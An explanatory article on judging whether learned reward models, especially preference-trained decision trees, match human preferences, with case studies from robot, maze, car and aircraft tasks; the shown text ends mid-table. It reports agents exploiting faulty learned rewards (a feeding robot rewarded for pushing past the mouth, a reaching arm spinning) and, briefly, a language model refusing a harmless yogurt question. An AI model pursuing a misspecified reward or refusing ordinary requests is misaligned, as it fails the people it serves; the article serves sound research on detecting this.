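# Can the structure of a learned reward model reveal whether it matches human preferences?

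## What a reward model is and what it means for it to match preferences

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a score to a state, an action or a text. Engineers use reward models in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. Cleaning a table or answering a medical question has no built-in score, so engineers ask people to judge examples and fit a function to the judgements. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a common step in training chatbots. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists filtering, reranking and automated evaluation as other current uses of reward models.

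If a reward model scores the wrong behaviour highly, an agent trained on it will tend to learn that behaviour and may become very good at it. One way to look for this fault is behavioural testing, which means checking the model's scores on chosen inputs, or training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Structural inspection examines the parts of the model itself, without involving an agent. These parts are the weights and internal features of a neural network or, in the rarer case of a decision tree, the tests and values that make up the tree. Whether inspection can replace some of the testing depends partly on what "matching human preferences" means.

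### How comparisons become a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method that much later research builds on. They showed people two clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. People could pick one, call them equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers excluded the pair. Each clip is a piece of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. Each answer is a preference label, a record that someone judged one trajectory better than another. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

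The reward model gives a number to every step, and the numbers in a clip add up to a total, R. To connect totals with human choices, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose A's rewards sum to 3 and B's to 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

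Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a surprising label changes the parameters much more than an expected one. People also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person chooses at random, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 0.88 to about 0.84.

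An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. People label some clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the reward model is fitted again. With 700 human labels, the method performed nearly as well as training on the real reward in eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 labels, gathered in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

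The process is much the same for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps: collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimising the policy (the agent's rule for choosing what to do, here the language model). People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores whole answers. The policy's training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model has some basis for scoring.

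The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this against the alternative that people judge by regret, or how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Regret fitted real human preferences better. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes two clips from a task that deducts one point per step. Both total −2, so the usual formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, even if one shows clearly better decisions. If people do judge by regret, a function fitted in the usual way may end up measuring how good each decision was, and anyone who interprets it as a reward will misread it.

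### Three things "match" can mean

Label accuracy is the easiest sense of "matching preferences" to measure. Researchers set some preference labels aside, fit the model to the rest, and count how often it ranks the held-out pairs as people did. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks for reward models focus mostly on accuracy.

In a more demanding sense, a reward model matches preferences if it ranks behaviours correctly outside its training data, including behaviours that no labeller saw. Ordinary test sets provide little evidence of this. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that fixed collections of labelled pairs cover too little to show how well a reward model will perform on new prompts.

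A reward model can also match preferences in the sense that an agent trained on it behaves as people want, which is usually what they care about in the end.

A reward model can fit its preference labels and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a neural reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They generated the labels from a ground-truth reward, which experimenters use to produce or check preferences and hide from the learner. Nearly every trajectory brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, and the model learned the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. To use invented numbers, the signed gap is 10 for a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 for a spoon at the mouth and −10 for a spoon 10 cm behind it. A reward of minus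 the distance gives these positions −10, 0 and −10, while a reward of minus the signed gap gives them −10, 0 and +10. The two formulas agree in front of the face, so labels from there cannot distinguish them, but the second gives the robot the most reward for pushing past the mouth and around behind the head.

The model ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers found the same pattern in two other tasks, reaching for a target and scratching an itch, each with more than 52,000 preference labels:

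| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success rate, agent trained on learned reward | Success rate, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents performed poorly because the learned rewards favored what they did, not because reinforcement learning had failed. The learned feeding reward gave an average of 277 to the worse agent trained on it and 124 to the agent that fed people properly.

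A learned reward can also produce good behaviour without matching the user's preferences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use the term silent misalignment for cases like this, where the reward favours something people would not, yet behaviour looks fine in the usual test conditions. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports an example in a small grid world. The learned reward differed clearly from the true reward but still trained a good policy. In an altered world,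 it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

How well an agent behaves after training on a reward model also depends on the agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and trained fresh agents on them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the more practice the original agent had between rounds of labelling, the better it ran and the worse the fresh agents did. The researchers suspect that the well-practised agent had filled the data with good running, leaving the reward model little information about how a beginner should improve. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to produce. So a disappointing agent does not prove that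 the reward is misaligned. For reading a reward's structure, the most sensible standard is correct ranking outside the training data, because label accuracy is easy to compute without examining the structure, and trained behaviour depends on the training as well as the reward.

Recent work on language models also finds that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the policies it trains, a mismatch that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and top-scoring models often failed to improve a policy that started from a different base model than they did. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model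 used in training rewarded the refusal, while a separate reward model not used in training penalised it. The second model is also a learned function, but its judgment seems more plausible here.

### Why accuracy leaves room for the wrong reward

The feeding reward is an instance of causal confusion, which means rewarding something that merely accompanied preferred behaviour in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the wider problem with CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin, and its training will not correct this.

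Held-out labels rarely reveal this because they usually come from the same source as the training labels. If spoons always approach from the front in the training set, they do in the held-out set too. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest-scoring behavior, which may be unlike anything in the data. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its reward model had correctly given a low score to folding the arm without spinning, but it scored folding while spinning higher than success.

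Tien and colleagues traced part of the problem to inputs that the true reward ignored, such as joint angles and speeds. When they removed these inputs, the agent improved drastically, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels rose only slightly. In some of their experiments, agents were worse when the reward model was more accurate, and even reward models with over 99% accuracy sometimes produced bad agents. More varied data and collecting labels throughout training both help. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. But nobody can label every situation in advance, and it is hard to list the ones that are missing.

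Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that training a policy to check a reward takes a lot of compute, and that a poor result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Inspecting the reward's structure could avoid both problems. Someone who could see "signed gap" in the feeding reward would know what was wrong and what to fix before training a policy.

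### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Some researchers build the reward model so that people can read it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, do this with a decision tree. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions. Each question is a split, which sends the input one way or the other, and each end point is a leaf, which here holds a reward value. An invented tree for the feeding robot might have two splits and three leaves:

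```
Is the spoon within 2 cm of the mouth?
 ├─ yes: reward +1
 └─ no:  Did food fall off in this step?
          ├─ yes: reward −1
          └─ no:  reward 0
```

To score a trajectory, one counts the steps that land in each leaf and multiplies by the leaf's value. A run with three steps at the mouth and no spills scores 3. A run with two steps at the mouth and one spill on the way scores 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula again gives the tidier run a 0.88 chance of being the favourite. (Fitting the splits and leaf values to labels takes a procedure of its own.)

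If the top question is changed to "Is the signed gap at most 2 cm?", the two trees give identical scores for spoons that stay in front of the face, and so have identical label accuracy on them. But for a spoon behind the head, with a gap of −10, the altered tree gives +1 and the original gives nothing. The fault is entirely in one line that anyone can read, but they might not notice it, because "gap at most 2 cm" sounds right. To notice it, a reader has to know how the sensor measures the gap and think of a position the spoon never reached.

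Most reward models are neural networks, which people interpret using explanations made after training. A common kind is the saliency map, which marks the inputs that push the score up or down. Tien and colleagues used one on the reaching reward and found that the reward rose as the arm moved away from the target along one axis. They knew the true reward and had already seen the agent fail, so the map explained a known fault. A saliency map is also separate from the reward model and can misrepresent it, whereas a tree is itself the reward function, provided that training uses its output unchanged.

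In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods reveal a model's reliance on irrelevant features, using image classifiers rather than reward models. They trained some classifiers to depend on a planted artefact, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and checked that others did not. Methods that mark influential pixels sometimes pointed to the artefact in classifiers that didn't use it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people spot the faulty models when they hadn't been warned of a possible artefact.

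That design includes both sound and faulty models, and its readers do not know which is which, as a fair test of structural inspection would require. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) claim in *Reward Learning with Trees* that a tree's readable structure gives "significant scope for traceability, verification and explanation". For verification, that claim depends on how often a reader given only a reward model's structure would call a misaligned reward bad, and how often the same reader would call a good reward good.

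The detection rate and the false alarm rate both matter, because someone who flags every reward model as misaligned will never miss a misaligned one. Suppose 10 of 100 reward models are misaligned, and someone inspecting them catches 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 good ones. Fewer than a third of the 26 flags are correct. If a researcher examines one reward model that they already know is faulty and finds the fault, that is one success under easy conditions, and it provides no evidence about false alarms.

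## How a reward tree with threshold splits is learned

In a threshold reward tree, each split compares one named feature, such as the distance to a goal, with a number. Ordinary software for fitting decision trees needs a target value for every example. Preference labels don't provide these values because they only compare whole trajectories. Gradient descent, which improves a neural network through many small adjustments, doesn't help either. A small change to a threshold usually doesn't move any trajectory step to a different leaf, so it doesn't show which direction would be better.

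Bewley and Lecue replace this hard problem with four easier ones. They estimate the total reward, or return, of each trajectory, divide the returns among the timesteps to get leaf values, grow the tree one split at a time, and prune it. The 2022 revision by Bewley and colleagues keeps these four stages but changes the methods for estimating returns, choosing splits and pruning.

### Estimating a return for each trajectory

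The labels form a graph in which each trajectory is a point and each label is an arrow from the worse trajectory to the better one. To turn the graph into returns, Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's model, which is older than the related Bradley–Terry formula and is based on the normal distribution. They record a firm preference as a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, to allow for mistakes, and the model converts 0.9 to a gap of 1.28 between the two returns. Least squares then finds the returns whose gaps are closest to those implied by the labels. In an invented example, firm labels for A over B, B over C and A over C each imply a gap of 1.28. The three gaps can't all be 1.28, because the first two would put A 2.56 above C, so least squares gives returns of 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C.

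A chain of comparisons also has to connect every trajectory to every other. Otherwise, two groups could each have a clear internal ranking but no comparison showing which group is better. Bewley and Lecue prevent this by including an already labelled trajectory in each new pair.

The revision fits the returns with the Bradley–Terry formula instead. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* that this matches other research and avoids capping the probabilities, which biases them. Bewley and Lecue had tried Bradley–Terry and rejected it because it gave a few trajectories returns several orders of magnitude above the rest, and because one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking. The revision reports that the choice makes little difference. The two projects may disagree because they used different fitting procedures.

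The revision also shifts the returns so that they are all positive or all negative. In a landing task that ends when the aircraft reaches the runway, the researchers make the returns negative, because positive rewards would encourage the agent to prolong its approach. In tasks of fixed length they make them positive, a choice they admit is arbitrary. Only the differences between leaves are therefore informative, and a positive value in a leaf does not mean that people liked what happens there.

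### Giving each leaf a value

Each leaf needs a reward for a single step, but the estimated returns belong to whole trajectories. Bewley and Lecue divide each return equally among the trajectory's steps, and give each leaf the average share of the steps that fall in it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the estimated return of trajectory $i$, $T_i$ is its number of steps, and $n_{il}$ is the number of those steps in leaf $l$. A 10-step trajectory with a return of 10 contributes 1 for every step, even if some steps mattered more than others.

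The researchers justify equal shares as the weakest assumption available, since nobody knows in advance which steps made a trajectory preferred. They also tried less crude methods. One chose all the leaf values together so that each trajectory's rewards summed as closely as possible to its return, but it gave extreme values to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step. Another used TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible values for a fixed tree, but it had to be rerun for every candidate split, which took seconds each time. Equal shares are quick to compute and less sensitive to small changes in the data, and the revision keeps them.

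### Choosing the splits

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage, the algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold that would separate some of the recorded steps, and keeps the best split. It doesn't check whether a worse split now would allow a better one later.

Bewley and Lecue define "best" by variance. The squared error of a leaf is

$$\mathrm{RSS}_l = \sum_i n_{il}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i} - r_l\right)^2$$

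which is small if the steps in the leaf all carry similar shares. The algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the total, $\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{parent}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{left}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{right}}$. Standard regression trees use the same rule, so existing fast software can do the work.

But variance is only loosely related to the purpose of the tree, which is to reproduce people's preferences. A split can make the leaves more uniform without correcting a single wrongly predicted label. The revision therefore adds a direct criterion. It counts the labels that the tree gets wrong,

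$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} = \sum_{(i,j)} \mathbb{1}\left[\,G(j) \le G(i)\,\right]$$

where people preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$, and $G$ is the total reward that the tree gives to a trajectory. A tie counts as an error. The algorithm chooses the split that removes the most errors and stops when no single split removes any, or when the tree has 100 leaves. Bewley and colleagues also tried a criterion based on the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it was much slower and tended to overfit.

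They compared the two criteria on three tasks in a simple simulator of fast jets: following another aircraft in formation, chasing one that moves erratically, and landing. A hidden reward formula supplied 1,000 error-free labels per run. The table gives the median performance loss over 10 runs, where 0 means the agent did as well as one using the hidden reward directly and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

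| Task | Neural network | Tree, direct criterion | Tree, variance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The direct criterion beat variance on every task, though only slightly on landing. On the landing and following tasks, trees grown with the direct criterion predicted the labels more accurately than the neural networks did, but agents trained with the networks still performed better.

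### Pruning

A tree with 100 leaves is hard to read, and many of its splits may fit accidents in the data. Pruning removes splits one at a time, merging two leaves at each removal, until only one leaf remains. The algorithm then looks back over the whole series of trees and keeps the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{error on the labels} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}$$

Bewley and Lecue undo the splits in reverse order and measure error by how far the tree's gaps between trajectories differ from the gaps implied by the labels. The revised algorithm removes whichever split increases the error least, and measures error by the number of wrongly predicted labels. The final aircraft trees had around 20 leaves.

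Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty α, and they used one value for all their tasks instead of tuning it. In the revision, that value is 0.005. If the error is a share of the labels, as it is in their plots, a leaf is kept only if it corrects more than 5 labels in 1,000. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a rule about a dangerous state that came up in only three or four comparisons. A rule's absence from a pruned tree is therefore weak evidence that people didn't care about it.

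### Why a corridor can beat the goal

An invented example illustrates a drawback of sharing credit equally. An agent has to reach a goal at the end of a corridor, and the people labelling its behaviour care only about the goal. Trajectories A, B and C have 10 steps each and estimated returns of 10, 4 and 0, so each step gets a share of 1 in A, 0.4 in B and 0 in C. The algorithm can split on whether the agent is near the goal or on whether it is inside the corridor.

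| Split | Steps of A, B and C that pass the test | Leaf value if passed | Leaf value if not | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the goal | 6, 1, 0 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| Inside the corridor | 10, 4, 0 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 3.44 |

The value near the goal, for instance, is (6 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 7, or 0.91. Before any split, the squared error is 5.07. Splitting on the corridor removes about two-thirds of this error and splitting on the goal removes about one-third, so the variance criterion selects the corridor split.

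This happens because each of A's four steps on the way to the goal carries the same share as each of its six steps near it. A split on the goal puts those four steps in a leaf with all of C's steps and most of B's, which counts as error, whereas a split on the corridor keeps all ten of A's steps together. The criterion favours whatever is present throughout good trajectories and absent from bad ones, so a goal that agents reach only towards the end is at a disadvantage.

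Better estimates of the returns wouldn't solve this. Even if the returns were 6, 1 and 0, equal to the number of steps near the goal, the corridor would still beat the goal, 1.31 to 0.80. With those returns, the joint fit that Bewley and Lecue rejected as brittle would choose the goal, because a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere reproduces them exactly.

The direct criterion doesn't reliably solve it either. Both splits rank A above B above C, so both predict all three labels correctly, and the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

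Further splits only partly fix the problem. If all the steps near the goal are also inside the corridor, splitting the corridor leaf again gives 0.91 near the goal and 0.74 in the rest of the corridor. An agent trained on this tree would still do best by going to the goal, so it would look fine in tests. But if someone moved the goal outside the corridor, the agent would receive 0.15 per step at the goal and 0.74 per step for waiting in the corridor. The tree would show this otherwise silent misalignment in a line that rewards the agent for being in the corridor.

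More varied data can remove the fault. Suppose the data also includes a trajectory D that spends all 10 steps in the corridor, never gets near the goal and has a return of 0. Splitting on the goal then reduces the squared error by 2.70, while splitting on the corridor reduces it by only 1.07. The direct criterion also favours the goal split, since a tree that rewards the corridor would rank D above B.

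An agent trained on the corridor tree might well produce a trajectory like D, which is one reason to keep collecting labels during training. In the revision, the researchers compare each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, then regrow the tree from a single leaf. Bewley and Lecue had extended the existing tree instead, and later experiments showed that this could lock in poor early splits.

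Another approach, used in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), is to have users give a reason with each preference. The reason "A got to the goal" would resolve the ambiguity left by the labels on A, B and C.

Bewley and Lecue suspect equal credit of causing a real fault of this kind, in a maze task with human labels.

### What a reader can trace

A reader can trace any reward to the rules that produced it. In one 20-step flight from the chase task, the aircraft passed through four leaves of the tree. Its reward rose as it closed in on its target and fell sharply when it dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues write this explanation as a short nested list of conditions, and they know of no method that could extract such a compact one from a neural network.

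A reader can also see which situations each leaf covers. Bewley and Lecue draw a small tree with one state variable and one action variable. The reward is −1 if the state is below 0.5. Otherwise it is 0 if the action is below 0.6 and 1 if not. On a plot of state against action, the three leaves are rectangles that fill the square. With more features, the leaves are higher-dimensional boxes that still leave no gaps, so the tree assigns a reward to every possible input, including inputs that no trajectory contained. This is the most useful property of a tree for diagnosing causal confusion, because the resulting errors usually occur on those inputs.

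Finally, a reader can trace a leaf's value back to the labels behind it. In the chase tree, the leaf for flying below an altitude of 50 has a very low reward and contains 30 steps from four trajectories. Bewley and colleagues found 49 labelled comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf. In all 49, the preferred trajectory was the one that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Another leaf had a high reward even though the aircraft was far from its target, because the leaf held a single step from one of the best trajectories in the data. A reader who checks how many steps support each leaf can discount such values.

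Tracing works less well on the corridor. The corridor's value traces back to the labels A over B, A over C and B over C, but a leaf for the goal would trace back to the same three labels. Tracing identifies the comparisons that produced a value, but it can't recover why people judged them as they did. The 49 comparisons are more convincing mainly because there are many of them and they all agree, though something else the low-flying trajectories had in common could in principle explain them.

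### What the method needs and what it struggles to express

The method depends on features that mean something to the reader. In the aircraft simulator, each step consists of 78 raw numbers describing the state before, the action and the state after. Bewley and colleagues call the choice of features "crucial", and worked with aerospace engineers to replace the raw numbers with 30 named quantities, such as distance, altitude and roll angle. The hidden reward formulas used only quantities from this list, so a tree could always represent them at least approximately. Real people may care about something that isn't on the list, and the algorithm can then only split on a stand-in. For camera images the method is close to useless, since a reader learns almost nothing from a rule about the brightness of one pixel. For linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, *Specifying Reward Functions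 for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats specifying the features as part of the learning problem instead of assuming that someone has supplied suitable ones.

A threshold tree also scores each step separately. It can't reward picking up a key before opening a door unless some feature records whether the agent already has the key. People may not judge behaviour step by step. Bewley and Lecue note that people tend to remember the end and the most intense moments of an experience, and that they may judge a trajectory by what the agent seems about to do. They showed the clips side by side on a loop to reduce the effect of memory. They defend adding up step scores as simple and mathematically convenient, and do not claim that people judge this way.

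Smooth rewards are also hard for a tree to represent, because each leaf holds one constant and the tree can only approximate a slope with steps. If a reward falls steadily with distance, ten levels might be a fair approximation. If it also falls steadily with the aircraft's tilt, ten levels of each can require 100 leaves, because every combination needs its own value. A linear formula can express the same reward in one line. The hidden reward in the following task was linear, and the trees fell furthest behind the neural networks on that task. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

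Rules that compare two features cause a similar problem. The rule "closer to the goal than to the hazard" has a diagonal boundary on a plot of the two distances, and a threshold tree must approximate it with many small rectangles unless someone supplies the difference between the distances as a feature. Trees trained by gradient descent can combine several features in one split, but Bewley and colleagues consider such rules far harder to interpret when there are many features. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites the possible loss of performance from readable forms such as trees as a reason to leave the reward model unchanged and explain it afterwards.

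## What inspection of threshold trees has found

The main published inspections of threshold reward trees come from the two projects that developed the method. Bewley and Lecue argue that judging whether a learned reward matches what people want largely depends on understanding its structure, because there is usually no true reward to compare it with. Their own experiments always had a true reward, so their trees were easier to check than a tree in real use would be. It also matters whether they inspected a tree before or after seeing how its agent behaved.

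### Four tasks and four sources of labels

Bewley and Lecue used four small simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a craft gently on a pad. FoodLava is a 10-by-10 maze with "lava" along the left side and "food" in the upper right corner. In RoboCar, a car has to reach a randomly placed goal and avoid four fixed obstacles.

Each task comes with a hand-written reward, which served as the ground truth. In the offline experiments, the researchers trained a "pilot" agent on this reward and stored its runs. They then collected labels on pairs of stored runs, fitted a tree to them, and trained five new agents on the tree. In one version, a synthetic judge gave 600 labels by comparing the runs' total ground-truth rewards. In the other, 62 people each rated 10 pairs of videos per task on a scale from 0 to 10, for 620 labels per task.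 The participants came from computer science and engineering research groups and from the researchers' non-expert contacts.

In the online experiments, the judge labelled the agent's latest runs, the algorithm revised the tree, and the agent continued training on the new version. This repeated for a set number of runs, after which the tree no longer changed. The 600 labels in these experiments came from either the synthetic judge or one person, who was one of the authors.

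| Task | Synthetic judge, stored runs | 62 people, stored runs | Synthetic judge, online | One author, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | As good as the pilot | Slightly below synthetic labels | Slightly better than with stored runs | Not tried |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below synthetic labels | Slightly worse than with stored runs | Crashed; close to the pilot in a second attempt |
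| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Did not go on to the food | Slightly better than with stored runs | Sometimes stopped short; close to the pilot in a second attempt |
| RoboCar | As good as the pilot | Sometimes ignored the goal | Slightly worse than with stored runs | Not tried |

### RoboCar: a reward for facing away from the goal

With the survey labels, the RoboCar agents sometimes drove to the goal. At other times they made no move towards it and just kept their vertical position on the map, y, close to 0. Bewley and Lecue then looked at the tree to find out why. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

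```
Is the goal within 1.16?
 ├─ yes: highest reward
 └─ no:  Is the goal within 5.84?
          ├─ yes: smaller positive reward
          └─ no:  Is y between −1.64 and 1.68?
                   ├─ no:  negative reward
                   └─ yes: Is the car facing away from the goal?
                            ├─ yes: positive reward
                            └─ no:  negative reward
```

The first two questions are sensible, since the hand-written reward also favours being near the goal and adds a bonus for getting within a distance of 2. The last two lower the car's reward for leaving a narrow band of the map and, inside the band, raise it for pointing more than about 124° away from where it should be going.

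The researchers trace the band to the way episodes start. The car always begins at the centre of the map, facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach. In most of the successful stored runs, the car therefore drove straight ahead and rarely left the band around y = 0. The band is the same kind of error as the corridor in the invented example above.

The tree rewarded facing away from the goal because, in many successful runs, the car first turned away to get round an obstacle. In many unsuccessful runs, it drove straight at the goal, hit an obstacle and stayed stuck for a long time, and under equal credit every stuck step counted against facing the goal. The two thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18 radians, are almost symmetrical, which Bewley and Lecue take as a sign of a real pattern in the data. A split on whether the car was touching an obstacle would have captured the problem directly.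 They aren't sure why the algorithm didn't choose one, but suggest that participants may have been inconsistent about penalising collisions. They could not explain another split, at −0.676 radians, and attributed it to chance.

They then followed one agent through its 1,000 training runs. By about run 50 it had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the band. Its visits to the goal increased until about run 700 and then declined. Two runs near the end were both in its top 10% by learned reward, but the agent reached the goal in only one of them. In the other, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

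This account is plausible but probably incomplete. The starting position can't be the whole cause, because the synthetic judge labelled pairs from the same stored runs and the agents trained on those labels did as well as the pilot. The survey differed in who gave the labels and in how the researchers chose the pairs. With the synthetic judge, they updated the tree every 60 labels and concentrated on runs that looked promising or uncertain. In the survey, they chose pairs at random, and they think updates would probably have improved the results. They did not rebalance the stored runs or delete the suspect splits and train again, either of which would have tested the diagnosis.

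Even a correct reading of this tree isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because the goal still has the highest reward. If each step earned 1 at the goal, 0.3 for facing away inside the band and −0.5 outside the band (invented values), a car that stayed in the band facing away for 200 steps would earn 60. A car that spent 40 steps outside the band and the other 160 at the goal would earn 140. Someone who assumed a perfect learner would therefore expect this tree to produce good driving. But the real agent learned early on to stay in the band and then explored too little to find something better.

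### FoodLava: a region that is too large

The hand-written reward in FoodLava is 1 per step in the food corner (where both coordinates are at least 8), −1 in the lava, and 0 everywhere else. Every boundary is a threshold on one coordinate, so a tree with four leaves could represent this reward exactly. The task therefore suits the method very well, and a reader can see the whole reward as coloured rectangles on a map of the maze.

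The faulty trees all made the high-reward region too large, by different amounts. With the survey labels, it covered the entire upper third of the maze, so the agents got through most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suspect that most stored runs that reached the upper third also went on to the food, so equal credit could not show that the last part of the journey mattered. With synthetic labels on the same stored runs, the region extended only a little too far down, and the agents sometimes stopped just below the food. The first online attempt with the author's labels had a similar fault, and the agent again sometimes stopped short. Agents generally did worse when the visible error was larger, but the published plots show their paths on top of the reward regions, so the two were never judged separately.

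The researchers illustrated a successful case with one of the five online runs that used the synthetic judge, picked at random. Its tree had nine leaves, and the leaf with the highest reward began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, almost exactly on the true boundary of 8 on both axes. The algorithm got there by trial and error. In the last few batches of labels, it split a leaf, merged it again, and then split it at a different threshold. With the final tree, the agent learned to go to the food quickly and consistently, apart from a few runs in which it got stuck elsewhere. The random choice makes this example more informative than a hand-picked success, but the labels came from a judge that applied the hand-written reward without error, which no human labeller would do.

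### LunarLander: a missing speed limit

In the first online attempt at LunarLander, the researchers fixed the tree after 100 runs and trained the agent for another 100. The agent kept a high score on the learned reward, but its score on the hand-written reward gradually fell. The tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground, regardless of vertical speed. The agent therefore approached the ground fast, which counted as a crash under the hand-written reward.

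In their second attempt, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of labels over 190 runs, so that the labeller had more time to react to the agent's behaviour. The new tree rewarded slow vertical movement and penalised descending faster than 0.55. The agent slowed as it approached the ground and landed softly.

This comparison is more convincing than the explanation of RoboCar, because the researchers changed something and both the tree and the behaviour changed to match. But there was only one attempt under each condition, and the labeller was an author who already knew how the first attempt had gone wrong. The second agent also trained for only 10 runs after the researchers fixed the tree, compared with 100 for the first, so any remaining fault had much less time to appear.

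None of the trees fitted to human labels split on an action. The researchers cautiously suggest that people may judge the situations an agent gets into more than the actions it takes. The tasks could also explain this. Of the four hand-written reward formulas the researchers give, only Pendulum's includes the action, with a weight of 0.001, so even a perfect tree would hardly have needed a split on it.

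### How well the aircraft trees performed

For the three aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues fitted each reward model to synthetic labels on 200 flights in each of the 10 repeats. The performance loss in the earlier table of their results is what they call the oracle regret ratio:

$$\text{regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Each G is a median total of the true reward. The first is for agents that use the true reward, the second for agents that use the learned reward, and the third for random behaviour. If the totals were −400, −440 and −1,400, the regret ratio would be 40 / 1,000, or 0.04, meaning the agent with the learned reward fell short by 4% of the difference between good and random flying. A negative ratio means the agent with the learned reward did better than the one with the true reward.

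The medians given earlier put the neural networks ahead of the trees on all three tasks, and so do the best of the 10 repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, direct criterion | Tree, variance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
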